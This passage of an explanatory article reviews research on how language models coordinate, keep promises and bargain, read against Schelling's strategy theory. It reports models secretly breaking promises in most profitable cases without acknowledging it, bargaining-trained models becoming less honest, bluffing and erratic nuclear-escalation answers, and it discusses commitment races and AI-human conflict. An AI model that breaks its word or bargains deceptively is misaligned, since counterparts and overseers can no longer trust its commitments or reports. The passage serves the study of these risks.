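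In a variation of the benchmark, models could reject every option and propose their own. In arms control, where the choice was to cooperate or not, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Schelling's theory recommends this kind of promise, but neither the benchmark's main questions nor Payne's rules allowed for it.

### Focal points without shared expectations

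Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can find focal points. They gave the models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The main comparison used seven models that anyone can download, and each answered every question 90 times with the options in varying order.

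When models were only picking an answer, they agreed with one another more often than people did. When the aim was to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models seem to agree largely because they have similar habits rather than because they look for what would stand out to a partner. Models from the same family agree even more often.

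More reasoning did not help the models coordinate, and sometimes it made them worse at it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list. The order was random, so a partner who saw a different order would have chosen differently. But when the researchers asked models for the option most culturally relevant to people, agreement rose to the human level or above it, which suggests the models had the knowledge to coordinate but did not use it unless prompted.

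Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict of interest. Two players separately decide which of them gets each disc on a board. If they choose the same player, that player receives the disc's value. If not, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers matched two models against the recorded moves of 93 students.

| Model and instruction | Model's average score | Student's average score |
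|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, no special instruction | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B, told to be greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B, no special instruction | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B, told to be greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 |

The larger model did about as well as a simple strategy of giving each disc to the nearer player. Telling either model to be greedy lowered its own score, because it claimed discs that the student also claimed. The smaller model was a much worse partner even without that instruction. The students' moves were recordings, so the students could not learn from a model's behaviour or punish it.

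### Promises that cost nothing to break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models and let each model choose privately whether to keep its promise. The models played six standard games in groups of three to five and broke their promises in 56.6% of cases.

Suppose three players each have five tokens and promise to put them all in a common pot, which the experimenter increases by half and shares equally. If all three keep their word, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one secretly contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each. In games with only two options, models broke their promises in more than 70% of the cases where doing so was profitable.

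Breaking these promises carried no penalty, so they were not commitments in Schelling's sense. The experimenters also wrote the promises, each game lasted one round, and some broken promises left the group no worse off. The 56.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a promise it had chosen and could be punished for breaking.

In most cases, the model did not acknowledge in its written reasoning that it was breaking a promise. If a model picks the action with the highest payoff without considering its earlier promise, a penalty will work only if it is among the payoffs the model considers, so a vague risk to the model's reputation may not be enough.

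However, models do not always maximise their own gains. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models, like people, reject low offers unless instructed to act as purely rational maximisers. Today's models are therefore harder to bully than the "cowards" in Kokotajlo's commitment races, who would accept anything above zero, though a single instruction may be enough to make the models accept such offers too.

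### Advisers, delegates and parties in their own right

An official who asks a model for advice only once may get an answer that would be reversed on the next run. Asking many times, in different words and for both sides of the dispute, would at least show how consistent the recommendation is. Forecasts need similar care. In Payne's game, Claude's predictions of its rivals' actions were off by an average of 85 points and Gemini's by 149. The worst mistakes came when a rival changed its behaviour near a deadline, and predictions based on a rival's reputation are least reliable when the rival has a reason to abandon it. Gemini once warned that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that it would stop short of one.

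A model that acts as a delegate raises a different problem, because its owner chooses its goals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training models to gain more from bargaining made them tougher but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, bargaining became more aggressive rather than settling on a fair middle. Sellers did better, but the total gain fell below that of untrained models. If each owner wants the toughest negotiator, this outcome could follow even if all of them would prefer honest ones.

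The insurance company in Schelling's example could make believable threats because everyone understood its incentives. A model's instructions are usually hidden, and its owner can change them quickly. They would serve as a commitment only if the other side could see them and they were hard to change.

Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which Payne cites, nevertheless suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because people then have less control. Schelling's black box relies on the same reasoning, but both sides knew the odds of its roulette wheel. In the benchmark, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the escalation questions. A leader who handed such a model the launch decision would be making a threat that leaves something to chance without knowing the odds.

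The researchers supplied the goals and the rules in these experiments, so the results do not show how an AI system would bargain for goals of its own. The researchers also gave no model a reliable way to bind itself, so the results cannot show whether models would rush into a commitment race. The work on focal points is more relevant to Goldstein's fear of a war between people and AI systems, in which both sides would have to recognise the same limits. Models that settle on the first item in a shuffled list could easily miss a limit that people find obvious, so people would be safer spelling out such limits to an AI system than relying on it to recognise them.
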